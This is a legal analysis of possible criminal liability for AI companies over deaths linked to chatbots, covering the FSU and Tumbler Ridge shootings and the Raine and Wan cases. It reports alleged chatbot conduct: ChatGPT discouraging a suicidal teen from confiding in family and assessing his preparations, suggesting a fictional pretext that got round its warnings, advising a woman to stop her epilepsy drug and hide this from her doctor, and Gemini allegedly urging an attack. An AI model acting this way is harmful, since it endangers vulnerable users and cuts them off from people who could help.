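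This makes Uthmeier's comparison with a person less helpful than it sounds. A librarian who answered the same questions from several callers, suspecting nothing, would not be guilty, but a friend who heard them all from one angry young man, understood what he was planning and kept answering might well be. The transcript may make ChatGPT look like the friend, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation before the shooting. Unless someone did, prosecutors would have to attribute the model's "understanding" to the company.

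OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. She said it gave factual answers widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company also said it had shared information about the account with the police after the shooting.

Supplying information can make someone complicit in a crime even if the information is public. For example, a person who looks up a bank's opening hours for a robber, knowing about the robbery, can be an accomplice. But intention is harder to prove when the information is public, because answering an ordinary question is weak evidence of wanting a crime to happen. OpenAI's claim about encouragement matters more, and a jury would need to read the whole log to assess it.

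In a suit against Google, the family of a Florida man who died by suicide alleges that the Gemini chatbot pushed him to stage a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport, NPR reports. If that is true, the chatbot supplied the idea as well as information. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that it referred the man to a crisis line many times.

#### What the prosecutors requested

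Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm others or themselves, and on cooperation with law enforcement, including the reporting of possible crimes. The request covers March 2024 to April 2026, and prosecutors asked for the date of every change. They also asked for organisational charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and for all of OpenAI's public statements about the attack.

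Lists of staff and managers would help prosecutors work out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", as Uthmeier put it. But "should have done" describes negligence, and a person can be negligent without intending to help a murderer. Uthmeier also spoke of people who knew that violence might occur and "still turned to profit", which sounds more like recklessness. If the subpoenas produce useful evidence, a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence might fit it better than the theory he announced, although prosecutors would then have to prove causation.

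The published list does not include safety test results, emails about launch decisions or any alerts on Ikner's account. These are closer to the internal documents that law professor Matthew Tokson thought a convincing case would need. Prosecutors may have obtained some of them in other ways, since the list covers only the subpoena they chose to describe.

The office's authority to bring charges could also be disputed, because it generally prosecutes crimes that affect more than one of Florida's judicial circuits and the shooting took place in only one. Prosecutors might argue that a chatbot available throughout the state meets that requirement, or they could leave any charge to the local state attorney, who is already prosecuting Ikner.

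#### The second case and the experts' views

In 2026 Uthmeier added the killings of two University of South Florida students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, to the investigation. The state alleges that the suspect, Hisham Abugharbieh, plotted the killings with ChatGPT's help and asked it how to dispose of bodies. The timing of each question would matter, because a helper who gives advice before a murder can be guilty of the murder, while one who first gets involved afterwards is normally guilty only of a lesser offence, such as helping the killer escape justice.

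Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, said in a story by the Florida broadcaster WUSF, carried by Central Florida Public Media, that she would not blame a chatbot, just as she would not blame a carmaker if someone used its vehicle to commit manslaughter. The comparison works well for intention, since neither company wants the death, but less well for safeguards, because software can scan a conversation for signs of violence, while a car cannot process a driver's description of what he is about to do.

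Tokson told the news agency AFP, in an article The Star published, that the case was tricky because a product had encouraged the crime. In earlier corporate prosecutions, such as Volkswagen's over emissions, human employees had made the choices that broke the law. He thought even a modest sentence could badly damage a company's reputation. Brandon Garrett of Duke University emphasised the higher burden of proof in criminal cases and considered regulation "a much more sensible system" than prosecutions.

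Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar at Stanford, expected the case to be difficult for the attorney general. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the case important whatever its outcome because it draws attention to the dangers of conversational AI.

#### The civil suit and the delayed trial

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but the suit relies mainly on consumer protection and public nuisance law. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* also lists product liability and tort claims. The state therefore does not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a murder. The case moved to federal court, but a judge there ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction and returned it to state court (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's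 Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations. Much of the evidence Stan describes concerns AI agents that attacked or gained access to other organisations' computer systems, which has little to do with the shooting. An injunction would not establish that OpenAI had committed a crime, but the civil case could uncover documents that interest the criminal investigators.

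In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office described the criminal investigation as "ongoing" in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By early December, there were no reports of charges against OpenAI or its employees.

Ikner's trial, originally set for 19 October 2026, is now due to begin on 8 June 2027 because the defence still has many issues to work through, including his mental state, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Florida does not have to convict Ikner before it charges an alleged accomplice, but it would have to prove in the accomplice's case that Ikner committed the crime. Ikner's trial may be the first time lawyers for both sides examine the chat logs before a jury.

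### Tumbler Ridge and the failure to report

The evidence that OpenAI knew of a threat is much stronger in the Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shooting than in the Florida one, where the chatbot allegedly helped but nobody at the company is known to have noticed. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had discussed scenarios involving gun violence with ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned the account months before the shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to NPR, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account and that employees were alarmed enough to consider alerting the police, but the company decided against it. The attacker evaded the ban by opening a second account.

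OpenAI's ban of the user's account makes a charge of complicity very difficult. Under Canada's Criminal Code, a person can aid a crime by failing to act, but only if the failure is "for the purpose of aiding" the criminal. A company that closes a customer's account is plainly not trying to help that customer commit a crime. Even if managers badly misjudged the danger, they would lack the state of mind that complicity requires. Prosecutors would be left with the difficult negligence case over OpenAI's duty to act.

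A company might be in a different position if it had deliberately avoided finding out more. In *R v Briscoe* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who had driven a group to the place where they raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. He had told them to do whatever they wanted, but not around him. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not considered wilful blindness, which treats someone as knowing a fact if he strongly suspected it and chose not to ask. An AI manager who saw the first signs of a planned massacre, suspected the rest and told staff to stop reading might also be wilfully blind. That would establish only the manager's knowledge, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the manager did something to help and intended it to help.

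Staying silent about someone else's plans is not normally a crime in itself. American federal law punishes people who conceal a serious crime, but only if the crime has already happened and they do more than keep quiet. Britain makes an exception for terrorism. Under section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person who fails without reasonable excuse to disclose information that might help prevent an attack can receive up to ten years in prison. That offence might apply to an AI company's employee who failed to report a user's plan for a political massacre, but not to one who failed to report a plan motivated purely by a personal grudge.

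American and Canadian privacy statutes allow companies to disclose user information to the police in emergencies that threaten life, but do not require them to. It may not be obvious that violent conversations amount to an emergency when the attack is still months away. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its procedure for referring accounts to law enforcement.

Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* identifies a possible duty to look for dangerous users as one of the central unresolved questions. Volokh worries that such a duty would require AI companies to monitor their users and guess which of them might commit crimes. A novelist researching a school shooting could easily trigger the same alert as someone planning one. But in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already monitored the conversations and judged them serious enough to justify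 a ban. A duty to tell the police in such cases would require much less new surveillance than a duty to look for all dangerous users.

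## Free speech, platform immunity and the company's other defences

An AI company charged with homicide in the United States would probably ask a judge to dismiss the case before trial. It would rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. If both defences failed, it would argue that the user had broken its rules, ignored its advice or been ill for years.

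### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Decades of case law would support the company's defence. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a reference book had led them to think were safe. A federal appeal court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) argues that most chatbot answers deserve similar protection, because developers who fear liability will stop their models from discussing whole subjects. Courts have also rejected suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song, the game Dungeons & Dragons and a Netflix drama. Those were civil cases, but a prosecution is a clearer use of state power, so a defendant could expect at least as much protection.

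A chatbot differs from a book because it writes for one person and can continue the conversation after that person reveals that they are suicidal. But Calvert (2024) points out in *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death* that the Supreme Court was not persuaded by a similar argument about interactive video games in 2011.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over the death of Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) expressed anything. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it hands decisions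 about content to an AI tool.

Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech. She later refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. Free speech advocates think she was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that she had misread Supreme Court precedent, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the decision.

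The critics are probably right, so a prosecutor would be unwise to depend on *Garcia*. If chatbot output had no protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and readers would be worse off even though no human had written the words.

Rulings in 2026 have not settled the matter. In July, a judge left open the novel questions in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, 2026). Plaintiffs suing Google over a suicide told a federal judge in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting has argued that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

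### Incitement, speech that is part of a crime, and suicide

If a court treated the replies as speech, prosecutors would need an exception to First Amendment protection. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish speech that is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action. Calvert notes that "directed" means intended, and nobody is likely to prove that an AI company intended a user to die. He adds that a company could point to the thousands of other young users who came to no such harm. Suicide is also generally not a crime, so it may not count as "lawless action". A mass shooting plainly counts, but the company would still lack the required intent.

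Another exception covers speech integral to criminal conduct. Someone who coaches a bank robber through a robbery cannot use free speech as a defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended to help murderers, a concession no AI company would make.

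The leading decision on suicide is *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, pretended online to be a suicidal young woman and made false suicide pacts with strangers. Two of them, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota law punished anyone who intentionally advised, encouraged or assisted a suicide. The state's highest court struck down the ban on advising and encouraging. It reasoned that because suicide was legal, words in favour of it were neither incitement to lawless action nor part of a crime. It also found the ban broad enough to catch people who merely discussed the subject.

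The court left the ban on assisting suicide in place. It thought the ban could cover words alone if they enabled a particular person to die, as instructions might. A trial judge then convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide, and an appeal court upheld the conviction. Companies can commit the offence too. In 2015 a Minnesota jury convicted Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organisation, of assisting a woman's suicide, although its volunteers had known exactly what she planned.

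The distinction between encouragement and instructions is awkward for prosecutors in chatbot cases. Their best evidence of causation is usually that the chatbot encouraged the user at a moment of hesitation, but under *Melchert-Dinkel* the Constitution protects encouragement. Instructions have less protection, but the company can more easily argue that the user would have found them elsewhere.

A manslaughter charge might avoid the Minnesota ruling, since killing someone is a crime even where suicide is not. The Massachusetts court reasoned roughly this way about Michelle Carter's words. The reasoning is a little circular, because a state could remove protection from almost any speech by first criminalizing what the words did. Other courts may require more, such as the pressure Carter put on a frightened teenager.

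Courts could also require prosecutors to prove a more culpable mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for making threats without proving at least recklessness about how others would take them. If courts applied the same rule to killing by words, prosecutors in California would have to prove at least recklessness instead of only criminal negligence.

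### Charging the design instead of the words

Prosecutors could try to avoid these problems by charging the company over how it built and ran the chatbot. After the *Garcia* ruling, the law professor Jane Bambauer made a similar point in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, saying that limiting civil claims to design avoids the free speech defence. Judge Conway had let the product liability claims proceed only to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not from the ideas it expressed.

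An AI company's obvious reply comes from the Netflix case, in which the family argued that they were complaining about an algorithm that steered vulnerable children towards a series about a teenager's suicide. The court answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." An AI company could make the same argument about almost any suicide that followed a conversation.

The strength of the design argument depends on what the company should have done differently. A duty to check users' ages or have someone read urgent alerts doesn't restrict the chatbot's output, but a duty to train it not to agree that life is hopeless does, even if engineers describe agreement as a design flaw. The argument is therefore most convincing when the company is charged with failing to act on a warning. However, prosecutors also find it hardest in those cases to prove that proper care would have saved the user.

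### Section 230

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains what a company must show to rely on section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. The company must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and another "information content provider" must have supplied that information. A forum can usually meet this test when a user posts instructions for a crime. A company whose own model writes the instructions has much more difficulty with the last requirement, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it.

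Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason. The magazine raises the possibility that the chatbot could count as a separate provider, which would leave its developer immune. But the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and a chatbot is neither in law. It would also be strange to leave a victim with nobody to sue.

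A better argument for the company is that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. Henderson and colleagues think the strength of this argument depends on technical design. A tool that only quotes web pages is close to a search engine, whereas a company that has trained its model on human ratings has done far more to shape the answers. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court refused Meta immunity in the *Bouck* case because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped to write advertisements. Meta later won on other grounds. If a company can lose immunity for advertisements that its AI merely improved, it is hard to see why OpenAI should be immune for replies that ChatGPT writes from scratch.

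Some lawyers still expect judges to interpret the immunity broadly, including one who told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend it "as far as possible". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that the immunity does not protect AI companies from civil or criminal liability, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, but it forbids states to impose any liability "inconsistent" with it, and courts have applied this to crimes. In 2016 and 2017 two Californian judges dismissed pimping charges against the people behind Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex, because other people had written the advertisements. Congress amended the law in 2018 to allow some state prosecutions for sex trafficking, but it made no exception for homicide. Federal prosecutors rarely have a homicide offence to charge, so these cases would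 usually fall to state prosecutors, who must deal with the immunity.

The company's two main legal defences, section 230 immunity and free speech, are also hard to combine. To use section 230, it must say that the words came from someone else, which weakens any claim that they are its own protected expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) suggests that a platform that loses one protection should gain the other, but adds that an August 2026 order by a federal judge casts doubt on this. A company that calls a chatbot's words its own would also make it easier for prosecutors to attribute those words to the company. Character Technologies avoided that problem by relying on its users' rights.

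A company that loses the section 230 argument can wait a long time for another chance to make it. On 10 August 2026 a federal appeal court dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against rulings that denied it immunity (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). That was a civil case, and each state has its own rules about appeals before a criminal trial.

### Defences based on the facts

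The remaining defences are available in both countries, and each is aimed at a particular part of the prosecution's case.

| Defence | Element it attacks | Is it a complete answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The user broke the terms of use | Breach and foreseeability | Only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented the misuse |
| The chatbot gave repeated crisis messages | Gross breach, and sometimes causation | Rarely, because other replies may have undone their effect |
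| The user was already ill | Factual causation | Only if he might have died when he did without the company's breach |
| The information was available elsewhere | Factual causation, and intention in a complicity case | Only if the case depends on information alone |
| The company followed industry practice | Gross breach | No, but it may be enough to create reasonable doubt |

Terms of use are a contract between the company and the user, so they do not bind a prosecutor. They are still evidence of precautions if the company enforced them. A ban on children shows little precaution if the company never checks anyone's age and can see that children use the product anyway.

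Warnings to users helped OpenAI defend *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024, even though OpenAI pointed out that its terms made users "responsible" for ChatGPT's output (Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024)). OpenAI won in May 2025, partly, as the ABA Journal notes, because it had warned users that answers could be wrong. *The Listener's First Amendment* adds that the claimant had failed to prove negligence or any recoverable loss. A warning about accuracy could help a company if a user died after following false medical advice, but it is of little use if the chatbot encouraged a suicide, because the danger did not come from inaccuracy.

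Misuse is a stronger defence when the user has killed someone else. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Her complaint alleges that the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT would have alerted "any thinking human" (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*), though both sides could be right if no human read the conversations.

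Crisis messages are probably the defence that would appeal most to a jury. Google points to Gemini's crisis-line referrals and says the chatbot told Jonathan Gavalas, the Florida man whose father is suing the company, that it was an AI (Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). But every crisis message also shows that the system had detected a sign of danger. A company that relies on having sent 100 of them will have to explain why it did nothing more after so many signs.

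Evidence of earlier illness supports the company's argument that the user would have died anyway, but if he described his illness to the chatbot, the same evidence helps prosecutors show that the danger was foreseeable.

The company's argument that the information was available elsewhere is good for general facts but weaker for advice tailored to one person. Tone similarly distinguishes a general bomb-making manual from a guide to blowing up a specific building, though he stresses that a developer has much less reason to foresee the attack than the guide's publisher does.

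Industry practice deserves some weight while experts disagree about how chatbots should respond to suicidal users. But only a handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, so industry practice may be little more than what the defendant and three competitors have chosen to do.

### Fair warning

A company could also object that it had no fair warning that running a chatbot might be homicide. People are entitled to know what the criminal law forbids before they are punished, and judges may not unexpectedly enlarge an offence and apply the new version to past conduct. For this reason, California's highest court refused in *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970) to extend murder to the killing of a viable fetus, even though the attack was deliberate and brutal. The legislature had to change the law. If the objection succeeds, it defeats the charge, however badly the company behaved.

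A defence based on lack of fair warning would probably fail against an ordinary manslaughter charge. Homicide laws apply to any means of killing, so prosecutors did not need a new statute to bring charges over the first fatal car crash. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can have fair warning without an earlier case on "fundamentally similar" facts, as long as the law is reasonably clear. A manager who ignores a report that a product is likely to kill people could hardly claim not to know that this might be a crime.

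The objection is much stronger if prosecutors need a new legal rule as well as new facts. Treating a model's calculations as the company's guilty knowledge would be a new rule, and so would a duty to report dangerous users to the police. In Florida, a company could also argue that a statute about killing by "another" does not clearly apply to corporations.

### What changes in England

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights would require an English court to respect freedom of expression, but it allows proportionate restrictions to protect health and prevent crime. English law has no equivalent of the near-absolute protection that American courts give to most speech, and Parliament has banned encouraging suicide since 1961.

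There is also no direct equivalent of section 230. Regulations from 2002 protect companies that host other people's material, even from criminal penalties, but only if they do not know it is unlawful. The protection covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", so it would be very difficult to apply to text generated by the company's own model.

Fair warning does have an English counterpart in Article 7 of the Convention, which allows judges to clarify an existing offence case by case but not to create a new one. The doctors in *Misra* relied on Article 7 and lost, so a company charged with corporate manslaughter would be very unlikely to persuade a court that the offence itself is too vague.

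## Two deaths assessed element by element

In England, a prosecutor deciding whether to charge asks first whether a jury is more likely than not to convict, and then whether a trial is in the public interest. Much of the evidence about the deaths of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan is still private, so this assessment has to assume the families can prove what they allege, which favours the prosecution. On that assumption, an element is rated "likely" if a jury would probably be sure of it, "arguable" if the case for it has a serious gap, and "unlikely" if it would probably fail.

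Both families are suing in California, so the American half of each assessment uses that state's offence of involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct created a high risk of death or great bodily injury. For the English half, we treat each death as if it had happened in England. Only the 2007 Act would apply, because both deaths came before the new rule on senior managers' crimes took effect in June 2026.

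### Adam Raine: the allegations and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025 by his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, he was soon confiding in it about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. The complaint alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about methods. He told it about four attempts or acts of self-harm between 22 March and 4 April.

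On 27 March, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "wise" not to open up to his mother. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. On the night of 10 April it allegedly helped him take alcohol from his parents without waking them, and a few hours later it assessed his preparations while acknowledging what they were for. He died on 11 April.

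His parents' lawyers say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age. They present the scores as records made at the time, but they may have produced them after his death, since anyone can run text through OpenAI's public moderation tool. The figures are also hard to reconcile. In the lawyers' one-page summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), 17% of his roughly 300 daily chats in April contained self-harm language, or about 350 a week, while the complaint gives "over 20" flagged messages a week. Either the two counts measure different things or the software missed most of the self-harm language. His last photograph, which showed what he had prepared, scored 0% for self-harm.

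The family's original suit focused on the release of GPT-4o, the model he used. They claimed that OpenAI had rushed it to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The complaint alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing, cutting months of planned safety work to a week. However, the team that reportedly complained of being "squeezed" assessed catastrophic risks, and a longer review of those risks might not have included any conversations with a suicidal teenager.

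The October amendment added allegations about two changes to OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 had listed self-harm among the subjects the model should refuse. On 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let distressed users "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section about taking extra care. The lawyers say these changes turn a case of reckless indifference into one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) noted in Time.

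The rules are less damning than the lawyers' summary suggests. The 2022 version covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not clearly include a boy describing how he feels. The 2024 version also required ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. The lawyers concede in the complaint that the 2025 version still included the rule that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If ChatGPT wrote what the family alleges, it broke OpenAI's rules, which suggests poor testing more than a deliberate policy.

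In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied causing it. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information through another AI service and a website, and had told ChatGPT that people around him ignored his appeals for help. OpenAI argued that he misused the product by discussing suicide, which its terms forbade, and by pretending he was inventing a character to get round its warnings.

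In early December 2026 the case was still awaiting trial in San Francisco with the other coordinated suits.

### Whether prosecutors could prove a case over Adam Raine's death

The judge in an English trial would have to decide whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty to protect him from suicide. The facts strongly favour the prosecution on this point, because Adam was a child, the system allegedly had his age on record, and its replies discouraged him from seeking help at home. However, no English court has recognised such a duty for a chatbot company.

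Prosecutors could cite *People v. Oliver* (1989), a California case in which a woman took a very drunk man home from a bar. He injected heroin in her bathroom, and she did not get help before he died. The court upheld her manslaughter conviction because she had taken him from a public place, where others might have helped, to a private one where only she could. A prosecutor could argue that ChatGPT's responses similarly isolated Adam by presenting the chat as the only place where he could be open. OpenAI would reply that Adam was still living with his parents and siblings.

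Whether there was a gross breach depends heavily on when OpenAI first tested GPT-4o in longer conversations. In August 2025, four months after Adam died, it published results showing that the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent a single message, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. It acknowledged that same month that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations. If OpenAI had run the longer tests before April 2025 and left the model unchanged, a jury might well find a gross breach. If it first ran them that summer, it could say that it found a fault and disclosed it, and prosecutors would have to argue that it should have looked much sooner. That argument would be reasonable, because the company had built a product for long conversations and must have known that teenagers were having them.

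Attribution looks easier in England. The chief executive allegedly chose the launch date himself, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have rewritten its rules on suicide without its senior managers. Prosecutors would have to choose carefully which company to charge, because an English jury cannot add together the failings of separate companies. According to the complaint, the non-profit parent publishes the rules, a subsidiary runs ChatGPT and another company owns the model.

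A California court may require proof that at least one employee was criminally negligent. The family has sued ten unnamed employees because it does not know who made the decisions. According to Fortune (2025), seven further suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI received internal warnings that GPT-4o was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If those warnings exist, investigators would want to know who read them and whether they mentioned suicide.

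Factual causation is a close question in both places. Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's argument that he might have died anyway. Prosecutors would answer that he had named 1 August as the date he would kill himself, but died on 11 April. If the last conversation brought his death forward by months, the law treats it as a cause. But he had harmed himself four times in the previous three weeks, so the August date is weak evidence that he would have survived April. The exchange on 27 March may be more useful to prosecutors, because he was asking, in effect, whether to let his family stop him. They would still have to make the jury sure that his family would have understood the sign and got him effective help in time.

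The two countries differ most on legal causation. An English jury could find that a distressed 16-year-old, drinking in the middle of the night, did not make the free and informed choice of a responsible adult. In California, OpenAI would cite *In re Joseph G.* (1983), in which a teenager survived a suicide pact that killed his friend. The state's highest court held that he was guilty of aiding a suicide, not murder. OpenAI would argue that California punishes encouraging suicide under a separate statute, which requires deliberate conduct, and that prosecutors cannot avoid this requirement by charging the same conduct as careless manslaughter. *Joseph G.* did not decide this point, but the argument would probably succeed.

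OpenAI's factual defences are weaker than they first appear. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested the fictional excuse, by offering to help if Adam was asking for a piece of writing, and that he soon used it. He did not use it on the last night. The family counts 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, so 100 directions to seek help would be about one for every 13 mentions. A jury would want to see what followed each direction. In California, OpenAI would also have its free speech defence.

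| Element | England | California | Evidence that could change the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Arguable | Arguable | The full chat log, and what the account recorded about his age |
| Gross breach or criminal negligence | Arguable | Arguable | Long-conversation tests from before April 2025, and proof that alerts existed at the time |
| Attribution | Likely | Arguable | Emails about the launch and the rule changes, with the names of those who approved them |
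| Factual causation | Arguable | Arguable | His medical history and his use of other websites |
| Legal causation | Arguable | Unlikely | Psychiatric evidence in England; in California, probably only a new ruling on the law |
| Overcoming the defences | Arguable | Arguable | Every crisis message, with the exchanges before and after it |

### Bowen Wan: the allegations and OpenAI's answer

Bowen Wan was an Amazon engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy. She sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Late that year she learned that she was losing her job. Astro Awani reported that her visa would expire in mid-February unless she found another job.

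EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the complaint by Wan's parents. Wan took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day and worried that it made her less fluent in interviews. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January 2026. It allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. ChatGPT praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug.

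She died on or about 12 February, roughly two days after the plan was due to end. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), which doctors diagnose when they find no other cause. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's reference range.

Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026, bringing eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Astro Awani reports that they also claim most of the critical exchanges were in Mandarin, in which OpenAI's safeguards allegedly worked less well than in English.

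OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. Withdrawing the model later does not excuse an earlier breach, although it might leave little for a court to order the company to correct. By early December there was no reported ruling on any of the claims.

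### Whether prosecutors could prove a case over Bowen Wan's death

A duty of care is much easier to establish here because Wan was not trying to die. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give patients misleading information that could foreseeably injure them. OpenAI would point out that, unlike a hospital, it does not accept people as patients. A judge would probably still find that a company offering personal answers about medicines must take some care over those answers. In California, prosecutors could treat the advice as something the company did, so the lack of a recognised duty to rescue would matter less.

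Proving a gross breach would be harder than the alleged advice suggests. The American label for Wan's drug calls for patients to come off it over at least two weeks, cutting the dose by about half each week, and a 25-day plan is slower. But those instructions cover how to stop the drug, not whether a person with severe epilepsy can safely go without treatment. The doctors cited by The Straits Times considered the plan unsafe. The alleged advice to keep it from her own doctor is more serious than the timetable.

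Even a dreadful answer does not prove that OpenAI managed its business appallingly, and no public evidence in the Wan case is comparable to the alleged warnings about GPT-4o and suicidal users. Prosecutors might begin with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in May 2025 with marking criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o earned 32% of the available marks and a newer OpenAI model earned 60%. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o nine months later. An answer could lose marks for leaving out something useful, so the scores don't mean that 68% of GPT-4o's answers were dangerous. Results for conversations about stopping medication, particularly in Mandarin, would be far more revealing.

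California's prosecutors could also rely on *People v. Burroughs* (1984). Burroughs, an unlicensed healer, used lemonade, coloured lights and massage to treat a man with leukaemia, who died of a haemorrhage. The state's highest court overturned his murder conviction but accepted that unlicensed treatment could support a charge of involuntary manslaughter if he had acted without due caution. The family's claim about practising medicine closely fits this precedent. But Burroughs chose the treatment himself, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen Wan's plan.

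The clearest senior decision in the case dates from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then restored it for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. Someone senior must have approved the restoration. If that person knew the older model gave worse medical advice, attribution to the company would be likely in both countries. If the discussion was only about the model's personality, prosecutors would have to find another decision, such as one not to test medical answers in Chinese.

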